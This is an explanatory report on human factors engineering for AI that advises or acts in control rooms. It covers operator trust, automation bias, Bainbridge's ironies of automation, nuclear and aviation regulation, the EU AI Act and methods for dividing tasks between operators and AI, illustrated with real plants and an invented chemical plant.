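# Human Factors in AI Systems That Support Operators or Act Automatically: Design, Testing, Use and Retirement

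## Operators and AI: the roles, the risks and the terms

An operator is the person responsible in real time for a running process, vehicle or service. Examples include refinery control room staff, reactor operators, pilots, air traffic controllers, grid dispatchers and anaesthetists watching ventilated patients. The process keeps going while they think, so a late decision can do as much harm as a wrong one. Human factors engineering is the discipline of fitting systems, procedures and jobs to what people can reliably do.

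Operators have supervised automatic equipment for decades. AI adds software that has learned its behaviour from data and may reach conclusions or take actions that nobody specified in advance.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

Operator-support AI informs, diagnoses, predicts or recommends, while the operator decides and acts. In November 2025 TotalEnergies was piloting such a system on one unit of its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, to forecast trouble before the ordinary alarms sound. Its maker, Honeywell (2025), reported that it had forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes ahead of the alarm, which gave operators time to correct the process. These are a vendor's preliminary results, and the announcement doesn't include the number of false forecasts. Operators need that number as much as the 12 minutes, because every false forecast takes their attention.

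Automatic AI selects and carries out actions itself, while the operator supervises, is able to intervene, or is absent. At Yokkaichi in Japan, the chemical company ENEOS Materials lets AI move two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators had set these valves by hand because conventional controllers could not cope with the effects of changing weather on the column. Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, trained an algorithm by trial and error on a simulator of the plant. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recounts that operators at first typed the AI's proposed values into the control system themselves. The AI then ran the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after a field test of almost a year. More recently, Yokogawa (2025) put several coordinated AI agents in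 direct control of gas treatment at an Aramco plant in Saudi Arabia and reported a significant drop in manual intervention.

While the Yokkaichi operators typed in the values themselves, the AI was operator-support AI. It became automatic AI once it sent values directly to the valves, and the operators' job changed from deciding on each value to deciding when to intervene. Engineers rank the arrangements between these two on scales called levels of automation.

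### Preset rules and unforeseen situations

Machines that act by themselves differ in whether people can say beforehand what they will do. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (September 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), uses this difference to distinguish automation from autonomy. It defines automation as acting on a specific task according to pre-defined rules. For example, a reactor protection system actuates when a measured value passes a set limit. It defines autonomy as a set of capabilities that lets a system respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before it went into service. The regulators add that a system can be autonomous without AI, and that many AI tools only assist human decisions.

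For operators, AI differs from conventional automation in how well they can understand it. The regulators note that reactor operators can memorise their plant's logic circuits and readily notice when one misbehaves. With many AI systems, operators can see little of how an input leads to an output. Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that the AI sometimes moves the valves in ways no human would think of. They learn from watching it, but they can no longer take a strange valve movement as a sign that something has failed. AI systems also vary in how autonomous they are, and Yokogawa says only that its algorithm can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

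The regulators sort AI systems by how autonomous they are and how serious a failure would be. Their requirements are strictest when a failure could significantly affect safety and people may not have time to check the output before it takes effect. In those cases, either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to contain its failures.

### A fault-diagnosis assistant

In a hypothetical chemical plant, two operators on a 12-hour shift have 20 faults to diagnose, an average of one every 36 minutes. These include sticking valves, drifting sensors and pumps losing suction. The plant installs an AI assistant that names the likely fault and recommends a response, which the operators accept or reject. The assistant gets both the fault and the response right 95% of the time. A later version carries out the response itself.

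An average shift therefore brings 19 right recommendations and one wrong one (20 × 0.05 = 1). But if errors are independent, about 36% of shifts have none (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36) and the other 64% have at least one. A plant that runs day and night has 730 shifts a year and can expect about 730 wrong recommendations.

The number of wrong recommendations that reach the process depends on the operators. Their catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they detect and correct. Their needless override rate is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. If the system makes 20 recommendations a shift and 5% are wrong, a catch rate of *c* lets through 20 × 0.05 × (1 − *c*) wrong recommendations a shift. An assumed catch rate of 80% lets through 0.2 a shift, or 146 a year. Neither rate means much without the other, because a crew that rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate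 but would also reject 19 correct recommendations every shift.

An accuracy of 95% is high for many uses, but some need far fewer errors. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) contrasts the 94% that AI engineers may talk about with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control needs. A hazardous plant can use an assistant that is 95% accurate only if an operator or an independent safety system stops its errors before they do harm. A version that acts by itself does not wait for the operator's approval, so the plant loses that protection against errors.

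### What happens to the operators

Workload is the demand that tasks place on an operator relative to the operator's capacity. It can be too low as well as too high. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) describes how automation can bring periods of low engagement and then sudden spikes in mental demand when something abnormal happens. Morrow and Hughes Green, human factors psychologists at the US nuclear regulator, see this in today's plants and expect more of it in advanced reactors.

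Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In its 2012 guide to reviewing human factors programmes, the NRC measures situation awareness against the plant's actual condition, so an operator can feel well informed and still have very little of it.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They distinguish it from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not use it because switching it on takes too long, or may follow its advice in a hurry without much trusting it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the AI is in the case at hand, and it can be too high or too low. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation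 system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Bye adds that engineers often say "trust" when they mean trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. When plant staff at Yokkaichi put the reliability of their AI at 100%, they were describing their trust, since no field test can establish such a figure.

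Complacency is monitoring a system too little because it usually works. Automation bias is using the machine's output as a shortcut, so that the operator follows wrong advice or misses what the machine did not flag. It can occur even when the operator is looking at the right screen.

Authority is the right, built into the design and the procedures, to start, approve, veto or stop an action. Providing a stop button does not give operators this authority. During the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, the plant could return to normal control at any time, but operators telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether it was OK to stop the AI. Morrow and Hughes Green warn that an unclear division of responsibilities can lead to hesitation or conflicting actions at critical moments.

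An example from the invented plant connects all six. At three in the morning, one operator is restarting a compressor, so the other is running the rest of the plant alone. The assistant's last 30 recommendations were right. An alarm reports a high liquid level in a distillation column. The assistant attributes the alarm to a drifting level sensor and recommends disregarding the reading and keeping the feed on. The assistant is wrong, and the column is filling. A screen two away from the operator's current one would show this through a rising pressure difference across the column, but after 30 right answers the operator trusts the assistant more than it deserves and no longer opens that screen. The operator is short of time and accepts the recommendation.

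Both operators now believe the level is normal, so they take further signs of flooding for more sensor trouble. When the column floods, a dozen alarms sound together, and workload jumps just when they understand the plant least. The operator at the compressor had doubts about the diagnosis, but the procedures did not cover whether one operator may cancel what the other has accepted, so nobody cancelled it.

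### Bainbridge's argument

Long before control rooms had AI of this kind, Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why capable operators are left with the tasks that designers could not think how to automate. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can, and the tasks that remain may be an arbitrary collection. Operators must also check that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not.

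People are poor at monitoring automatic systems. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also calls monitoring "an impossible task" on logical grounds, because the automatic controller is there because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator is supposed to judge whether it is doing the job well.

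Automation removes the easy parts of an operator's job and makes the hard parts, such as taking over manual control, harder. Manual skill fades without use. A practised operator brings the process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an unpractised one makes it oscillate around the target. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often, and they build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an emergency doesn't allow time for this. Emergencies also tend to need unusual actions, so the person taking over should be more skilled than average but is likely to be less skilled.

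Bainbridge's remedies include better alarms, automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and regular practice, either at the controls for a short period each shift or on a simulator. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

The paper's argument draws on other people's experiments, which had mixed results. In one, manual control beat the autopilot when there was a single loop to manage, but the autopilot did better in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying. Automation can therefore help under high workload. But in a study that Bainbridge reports, computer advice made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

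Later experience has mostly supported Bainbridge. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that reuses Bainbridge's title, the retired US accident investigator Strauch traces the same problems through later accidents and judges them unresolved. Removing the operator altogether is seldom a solution. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) find very few situations where complete automation is both mandatory and achievable, so most tasks end up divided between people and machines.

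A more accurate assistant can let fewer errors through even if operators get worse at catching them. Suppose the assistant improves from 95% to 99.5% accuracy. The operators now meet a wrong recommendation once in ten shifts instead of once a shift, so they get much less practice at recognising one. Even if they caught none, 0.1 errors a shift would get through, half as many as with the weaker assistant and an 80% catch rate. But the plant can no longer name the operator as the safeguard against the remaining errors, some of which may be the dangerous ones.

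### The decisions at each stage of a system's life

Bye observes that designers have often left the human role until last, although a role such as human oversight has to be part of the design from the start. Every stage of a system's life requires a decision about the operators, and if the project team overlooks it, the decision is made by default.

| Stage | Human factors decision | In the invented plant |
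|---|---|---|
| Concept | What the operators' job will be once the AI is there | Should the assistant only advise, or also act? |
| Design | Function allocation (which functions go to people, to machines or to both), with the authority and the handover of control that follow from it | Which responses need approval, and who may cancel one? |
| Development | Which AI errors operators can be expected to handle | Is 95% enough for every kind of fault, or should the assistant stay silent on some? |
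| Testing | What operators and AI must achieve together in integrated system validation, a test of the complete system with real operators in realistic scenarios | What catch rate must crews reach when testers plant wrong recommendations? |
| Introduction | When the operators are ready, and how much the AI may do at first | Do crews make their own diagnosis before they see the assistant's? |
| Operation and change | Which signs of drift (the loss of fit between a model and the conditions it now works in) or of changed operator habits call for retraining, retesting or withdrawal | Who checks the assistant's accuracy after the plant changes its feedstock? |
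| Retirement | Which functions return to people, and whether they can still perform them | Can operators who have always had the assistant diagnose 20 faults a shift alone? |

The stages do not run strictly in order. When the assistant changes from advising to acting, the plant has to go back to the concept stage and decide again what the operators' job is, because they no longer approve the response and can only step in after it has begun. This is so even though the change could look like a software update during operation, with the same model and the same 95%.

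## Planning the human factors work and finding the rules that apply

In a human factors plan, the project team records who will make each decision about the operators, at what stage and on what evidence, and who may stop the project if that evidence is missing. Nuclear power has a detailed model for such a plan. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judge an applicant's programme by the criteria in the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, revision 3, 2012). A team in any industry can use the same criteria as a list of what to include in its plan.

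### Writing the plan

The NRC divides the work into twelve elements and begins with programme management, which produces the plan. The team first states its goals for operators, who should be able to finish their tasks in the time available, stay aware of the plant's condition, carry an acceptable workload, and notice and recover from errors. These goals later become a basis for the tests. The team also lists its assumptions and constraints, meaning the parts of the design it must accept, such as a fixed number of staff. An AI model that management has already bought belongs on this list.

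The human factors team needs the authority to hold back the delivery, installation or use of deficient human factors products, such as displays, until they are fixed. For an AI system, the plan should extend this authority to the model. Otherwise the team could not block a model that gives confident but wrong advice on a clear display. Several departments may share the human factors work, but the plan has to name the one that leads it.

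The team also logs every human factors issue and keeps it open until the possible harm to operators' performance is acceptably low. The log shows who is responsible for each issue and what they did about it, in enough detail for an outsider to follow. If they did nothing, they have to justify that. The team can keep the log in an existing fault-tracking system.

In the invented chemical plant, an operator trying out an early version of the assistant points out that the pressure difference across the column is shown two screens away from the advice about the column's level. The team logs the issue and will close it only when crews in the simulator check the pressure difference before accepting such advice. Moving the reading to the same screen would not be enough, because crews might still not look at it.

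The plan also covers suppliers. The NRC expects every relevant subcontract to include human factors requirements, and expects regular checks that the subcontractor meets them. The plant's contract for the assistant should therefore require the vendor to disclose error rates for each kind of fault and to notify the plant before changing the model.

Before design starts, the team reviews operating experience. It interviews plant staff and, where a technology is new to the plant, looks at other facilities that already use it. Findings such as the telephone calls at Yokkaichi about whether it was OK to stop the AI belong in the log. The team can write down its method for each later element before doing the work. NRC staff prefer to review methods at that point, because applicants can still change them easily.

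The NRC wants the programme to run at least from the start of design to the end of the plant's initial startup tests. One element, human performance monitoring, continues during operation. The table shows where all twelve elements fall in the life of a system and what else a plan for AI needs.

| Stage | NRC elements | What to add for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Programme management; operating experience review | Uses for which the AI is not intended; reasons for preferring AI to something simpler |
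| Design | Analysis and allocation of the plant's functions; task analysis; staff numbers and qualifications; human actions that matter most for safety; design of displays, alarms and controls | Which data the model needs, and which faults those data must include |
| Development | Procedure development; training programme development | Selection and labelling of training data; accuracy for each kind of fault |
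| Testing | Human factors verification and validation | A record of the exact model version that crews tested |
| Introduction | Design implementation | Proof that the installed model is the tested one |
| Operation and change | Human performance monitoring | Limits for drift; rules for retraining and model updates |
| Retirement | None | Which functions return to people, and how they keep the skills for them |

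The NRC's monitoring element covers changes to the plant, and a model update is such a change, but the team still has to decide how large an update must be before crews repeat their tests. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that retraining can introduce new biases, and that earlier proof of performance can quickly become obsolete when a system adapts to new data. It is safer to set the rule before anyone is waiting for a particular update. The team at the invented plant might decide to measure accuracy again for every kind of fault after any retraining, and to send crews back to the simulator if the assistant has begun to make new kinds of error.

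### Matching the effort to the risk

Few projects need to do all of this in full. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC use a chart with four regions to judge how much scrutiny an AI system needs. The chart combines their two scales, the significance of a failure and the AI's autonomy.

| | People decide, with help from the AI | The AI decides, with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three: people can check the output before anyone acts on it, and the checking must be robust | Region four: there may be no time to check, so the AI must work properly or sturdier equipment must contain its failures |
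| **Failure has minimal or no effect** | Region one: developers may have the most freedom | Region two: the model needs upkeep, because people have less time to step in |

A system's position on the chart depends on how people use it, and the invented assistant occupies several regions at once. Its advice on a sticking valve in a cooling-water line belongs in region one. Its advice on the column level belongs in region three, and moves to region four once the assistant carries out the response itself. Advice can also move into region four without any change to the software, because region three depends on people having time to check, and the operator alone at three in the morning had very little.

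A team should therefore grade each function separately. Suppose that wrong advice on 3 of the 20 faults in a shift could lead to a chemical release, and that the assistant is 95% accurate on these as well. It would then give about 110 wrong recommendations a year on dangerous faults (3 × 0.05 × 730) and about 620 on the others. If operators catch 80% of the errors, they will miss about 22 of the 110. Most of the task analysis and simulator time should go to those three faults. The team should also check that the assistant is 95% accurate on them, since the model may have been trained on few examples of rare faults.

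An AI in the low regions of the chart can still carry indirect risks. The regulators describe an AI that analyses maintenance data for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. Less maintenance could cause more turbine trips, and each trip can shut down the reactor and put demands on its safety systems, even though a failure of the AI seems harmless. The chart helps people think through such cases, but it does not measure risk, and the regulators do not claim that it does.

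The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more formal procedure for new reactors. NUREG-0711 grew out of reviews of large light-water reactors, but some new designs may have no conventional control room or may run with little human monitoring. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) therefore helps its staff fit each review to the application. It is for applications under 10 CFR Part 53, a licensing framework open to any reactor technology.

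Reviewers first describe the plant and how people will run it. They then select the features that matter most for safety and are likely to make human actions difficult. Next, they decide which of the applicant's human factors activities to examine for those features and which standards to judge them by. Finally, they combine these choices into a review plan. Developers can follow the same steps to predict what reviewers will examine most closely.

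In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed a similar principle for AI tools that approved organisations use. Under the proposal, a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A team that wants to avoid qualification therefore has to show that the check happens.

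### Binding rules and guidance in nuclear power

Plans often list laws, standards and advice together, although a project may depart from advice if it has good reasons. In US nuclear power, the binding requirements are in laws, regulations, licences and orders. NUREG-0711 is non-binding guidance that helps NRC staff check compliance with regulations, such as the one requiring control rooms to reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles. An applicant can propose another method, but a method can become binding once the NRC has approved it. For certain parts of an approved reactor design, the applicant needs the NRC's permission before changing the plan for the human factors work.

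Part 53 is binding too. For operating licences, the NRC lists the main human factors requirements as human factors design, a concept of operations, function allocation, operating experience and a staffing plan. The scalable review procedure is guidance on how NRC staff check these requirements. The joint paper with the four-region chart has even less legal weight, since CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. They also warn that approval by one regulator does not commit the others.

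In the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. *Human Factors Engineering in the Design of Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) is an IAEA safety guide, so it gives recommendations. The standards bind the IAEA's own operations and those it assists, and many states adopt them in national rules. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) has a lower status because it appeared in a series that the agency calls informational. It offers general guidance on AI across a plant's life and describes the industry's use of AI as mostly pilot projects. A project team can use it for ideas and cases, but complying with it would not by itself satisfy any regulator.

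### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and two of its articles on high-risk AI systems deal directly with operators. Article 14 requires providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

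Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before putting such a system into use. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate, so project teams have to choose a figure and justify it.

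These duties have not started yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Rules for the uses listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. The list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, so it matters to grid control rooms. Rules for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

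Chemical production is not on the infrastructure list. The invented assistant could still be high-risk if it were a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that needs an outside assessment. The plant should determine whether the assistant is high-risk at the concept stage and record its reasons.

Late standards make planning harder. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that it complies with the matching legal requirements. But according to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A team that starts now has to work from the articles of the law and leave time to adjust when the remaining standards are published.

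### Aviation in 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to aircraft and air traffic equipment under EU aviation law. Instead, under *Article 108* of the Act, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) extends this to further parts of the aviation regulation. The high-risk requirements include Article 14 but not the duties of deployers in Article 26, which are in another section of the Act.

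EASA responded in November 2025 by publishing NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal contains general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the standards to individual areas of aviation.

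In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which is open for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the agency's technical guidance to advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. None of these texts is binding yet, but they indicate what evidence EASA will probably want. In its conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what a system should not be used for, and whether people can realistically do what the applicant expects of them in abnormal conditions.

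### A gap analysis for a reactor control room

Where no standard covers an AI system, a team can compare the system with the closest existing standards. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC outline this approach for a plant that wants to use AI to help reactor operators make decisions. The plant first describes what the AI is for, which functions it takes over, what new tasks it creates for people and how they can intervene. It then collects the standards on control rooms, software safety and the classification of safety functions, and checks where they do not fit the system. For each gap, it finds a way to control the remaining risk.

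The regulators do not carry the example through, but their paper contains enough about the weaknesses of AI to fill in the main gaps.

| Usual basis for confidence | Gap with an AI aid | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Operators know how their instruments work and notice a faulty one | They can see little of how the AI reaches its advice | Show the AI's uncertainty; raise an alarm when its performance is doubtful; keep independent instruments in view |
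| Engineers can analyse how equipment fails | In 2024 the regulators knew of no way to calculate an AI component's probability of failure | Use conventional equipment to keep the AI's output within safe limits |
| Tests show how the software behaves | Most AI has far too many internal states for tests alone to give much assurance | Split the AI into smaller modules with defined tasks; add protection that does not depend on it |
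| Earlier test results still hold | New data or retraining can change performance | Control model versions; watch for drift; test again after retraining |

Some of these remedies suit an advisory aid better than others. Conventional equipment can easily stop an AI from opening a valve too far, but limiting a written diagnosis is harder because the same sentence, such as "the level sensor has drifted", can be safe or dangerous depending on the situation. Much of the protection for an advisory aid therefore has to come from independent instruments and from operators who have time to read them. The plant has to test whether crews do read them.

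The analysis can also end with a decision not to use AI. The regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, and note that some failures would be so serious that a plant could hardly justify relying on AI. In the invented plant, a conventional alarm on the pressure difference across the column would warn of flooding without a diagnosis from the assistant.

### A set of requirements from aviation

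Designers have a lot to work out when they are given general duties such as "effective oversight". *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) turns these duties into 165 detailed requirements for AI that works with pilots and air traffic controllers. Existing requirements grew out of decades of incidents and experience, and Kirwan doubts that this process can keep up with AI. When airlines introduced cockpits with electronic displays, a series of accidents involving automation followed.

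The requirements fall into eight areas: human-centred design, roles and responsibilities, sense-making, communication, teamworking, management of errors and failures, competencies and training, and organisational readiness. Sense-making, which includes situation awareness and explanations, is the largest, with 44 requirements. EASA's guidance contains 51 of the 165 requirements. Kirwan's counts for the separate categories add up to 167 rather than 165, a small discrepancy that anyone turning the set into a checklist should know about.

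Between December 2023 and January 2025, Kirwan went through the requirements with the design teams of three prototypes, usually for a full day each. One helps a lone pilot recover from a sudden shock by directing attention to the right instruments. Another helps a crew choose a different airport when the weather turns bad. The third takes over repetitive tasks from a controller in a remote tower, who can veto its actions. The review of the first prototype raised 27 issues and led to several refinements, including to how the display shows whether the AI is on. Many questions about training and organisation had no answer yet because the designs were at too early a stage.

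The teams found the reviews useful, but this is modest evidence. Kirwan both wrote and assessed the requirements, and there was no comparison group that used an older set. The trial shows that the questions bring up issues designers want to deal with, but not how many issues the questions miss or whether operators make fewer errors with the resulting design.

The AI Act does not ban large language models from safety-critical systems, although Kirwan leaves them out of the requirements on the ground that it currently does. The Act prohibits uses such as social scoring, and it regulates large language models as general-purpose AI. Kirwan cites a web article that the European Parliament published in 2023, before the Act was finalised. A high-risk system built on a language model has to meet the same requirements for accuracy, robustness and oversight as any other high-risk system. That may be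 difficult, but planners should judge from evidence whether the system can do it.

### How plans fail

A plan can include all twelve of the NRC's elements and still fail because the team does them in the wrong order. Suppose the invented plant chooses a model that needs ten minutes of sensor readings to identify a fault. The team then does the task analysis and learns that operators have six minutes to cut the feed once the column starts to flood. The model's advice will arrive four minutes too late, and a clearer screen or more training won't fix that. If the team had done the task analysis first, it would have made identifying the fault within six minutes a condition of the purchase.

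Kirwan observes that when human factors work starts late, training is the only significant way left to improve how people and AI perform together, and calls this a poor strategy. The NRC also warns against relying too heavily on programmes to make up for weaknesses in a plant's design. A common sign of this problem is an issue log in which entry after entry is closed with a promise to train the operators.

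Dates are the easiest thing for an auditor to check. If the organization ordered the model before doing the task analysis, the analysis probably had little influence on the choice of model, and the function allocation may look much like the vendor's list of features. An accuracy figure that nobody can break down by kind of fault is another warning sign, because it means no one has compared the model's errors with what operators can catch.

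An auditor can also ask when the human factors team last delayed something, and who had to agree. A team that has never delayed anything may have had a good design, but if nobody knows who would have to agree to a delay, the team has formal authority that it can't use in practice. The auditor can also check whether the human factors budget continues after the assistant goes live. If it doesn't, nobody will have the time to test the first update with a crew.

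## Deciding which tasks the AI should do

The team should start function allocation by identifying the functions, the things that must be done to keep the plant running safely, and decide later who or what does each one. A vendor's feature list is a poor starting point because it begins with what the software can do.

### A procedure for dividing the work

"Handle faults" is too broad to assign to the AI or the operator as a single task. In the invented plant, the team splits it into noticing an abnormal reading, identifying the fault, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking that it worked. For each of these functions, the team then asks whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. Dickerson and colleagues take these two questions from a method that the NRC published in 1983.

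A flowchart by Dickerson in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms*, a slide presentation from the NRC's research office, bases the choice on whether complete automation is mandatory and achievable. If it is both, the machine does the function alone. If it is mandatory but not achievable, the team automates everything it can and gives the rest to people. If it isn't mandatory, the team determines which functions people must perform, then chooses whether to automate all the others, only those that machines do best, or none.

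Suppose that the pressure in the plant's column can pass the safe limit within seconds when cooling fails. No operator can react that fast, so the response must be automatic, but a relief valve and a conventional trip can provide it without AI. Fault diagnosis doesn't have to be automated, since operators diagnosed 20 faults a shift before the assistant arrived, and an assistant that is wrong once in 20 times can't do the job alone. Sometimes a regulator determines what can be automated. EASA stated in its March 2024 concept paper that it would at first accept no machine-learned components in the most safety-critical categories.

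Some tasks can be left to a physical process instead of a person or software. Dickerson and colleagues describe a tube rupture in a reactor's steam generator. The reactor normally shuts down automatically, with the operator as backup. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator, closing several valves in quick succession, while natural circulation of the water cools the core without anyone controlling it. Automation could close the valves, freeing the operator for the harder decisions. Natural circulation needs no operator during the event, but it still depends on people, since a maintenance worker may have left a valve in the wrong position months earlier.

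After dividing the functions, the team counts the work that the division creates. Dickerson notes that giving the machine more to do lightens the operator's load but adds monitoring and communication. People may also disengage, or distrust the machine and take manual control at a bad moment. The team should therefore record, for each function given to the AI, who will notice a failure, which reading will show it and how quickly they will notice. In the invented plant, the assistant removes 20 diagnoses a shift and adds 20 recommendations to judge. Operators must also watch for faults on which the assistant gives no advice and for failures in the sensors that feed it. Whether this is less work than before depends on how long each check takes.

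The team shouldn't expect to allocate tasks correctly the first time. *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (IAEA, 1992) concludes that no fully deterministic solution exists. It recommends several cycles of identifying tasks, assigning them and evaluating the result, with the plant's operations managers taking part in the evaluation. It favours automating work that is rigidly prescribed, tedious or stressful, provided that the remaining job still makes proper use of the operators' abilities. It also recommends that systems fail gradually, so that operators never suddenly have to control something they have rarely practised. A diagnostic assistant can hardly ensure this by itself, because a wrong diagnosis can look just like a right one.

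### The Fitts list

The best-known aid to dividing work between people and machines is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951 for a report on air traffic control. In the list, people are better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts at the right moment and using judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine operations, reasoning from fixed rules and doing many things at once. Engineers still call this approach HABA-MABA, for "humans are better at, machines are better at".

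Designers liked the list because it was simple and let them justify each assignment without data from the specific plant. But machines have since become good at much of the work it assigns to people. In 1992, the IAEA group still counted pattern recognition among the uniquely human capabilities, yet that is almost all the assistant in the invented plant does. A team that applied the old list literally would give operators the task for which the plant bought the AI.

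The list is meant for dividing up a fixed amount of work, but automation changes the work, so updating the entries wouldn't be enough. At Yokkaichi, deciding when to stop the AI was a task that hadn't existed when operators set the valves themselves. A 1993 framework by Hilburn and colleagues, which Dickerson and colleagues describe, allows for such changes. In it, a designer can hand over a whole task, split it into parts, or transform it so that the person does something different.

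Comparing people with machines also takes data. Function allocation methods assumed that designers would have large amounts of human performance data that they could adjust to a new design. In 1985 Price, who had worked on the NRC's methods, judged that such data would probably never exist. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have run simulator studies with process operators for twenty years, quote this judgment in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and agree with it.

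The idea behind the list has nevertheless survived. Dickerson and colleagues found that few recent papers name the list, but nearly all recent papers on keeping people involved still separate human tasks from machine tasks, giving detection and routine work to the machine and decisions to the person. That division is a reasonable first guess, but the team still has to check it against the actual AI and job.

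### What NRC staff found in the newer methods

The main technical basis for the NRC's guidance on function allocation dates from the early 1980s, so Dickerson and colleagues looked for reasons to update it. They searched three databases for 64 keywords and found 8,729 sources after removing duplicates. Screening by title left 2,088, and screening by abstract left 638. After reading full texts and following up reference lists, they kept 123.

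About 39% of these describe qualitative methods, which sort possible allocations by descriptive criteria, often with the help of experts. Another 27% mix qualitative and quantitative methods, and 24% are quantitative, using models, simulations or measurements of people's performance. Quantitative methods are not significantly newer than qualitative ones. Dickerson observes that teams tend to use qualitative methods early in a design and quantitative methods once there is something to measure. In the invented plant, engineers and operators could likewise make a first allocation through discussion, and a second could follow simulator trials.

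Of the 123 sources, 111 discuss how to keep people involved. They largely agree that designers should not automate everything they can, and that people should keep making the decisions, especially in high-risk situations. Displays should show what the automation is doing and whether it is available, and operators need ways to redirect it or switch it off. Most of the papers recommend moderate automation, in which the machine acts only after the operator approves, or acts and gives the operator a set time to intervene. All 111 favour shifting tasks between person and machine over a fixed division.

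This finding reflects agreement among authors, and counting papers does not measure how large an effect is. The search also had gaps. The team dropped every keyword that returned more than 1,000 results, including central ones like "function allocation", and relied on reference lists to find papers it had missed. It also left out medical human factors, so its conclusions may not apply to hospitals.

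### Four stages, each with its own level

Many of the methods in the review derive from a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The model divides a task into the stages people go through to process information, and gives each stage its own level of automation, from low to high.

| Stage | What happens | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Sensing and registering data | A monitor draws attention to an abnormal reading |
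| Analyse | Combining data into an assessment | Software suggests a diagnosis |
| Decide | Choosing among possible actions | Software recommends a drug and a dose |
| Act | Carrying out the choice | An infusion pump delivers the drug |

The levels can differ from stage to stage. A hospital could automate the diagnosis almost fully and leave the treatment to a doctor, or have a doctor's diagnosis trigger an automatic treatment. A team that assigns one level to the whole system, instead of one to each of the four stages, may overlook where the machine has taken over a choice.

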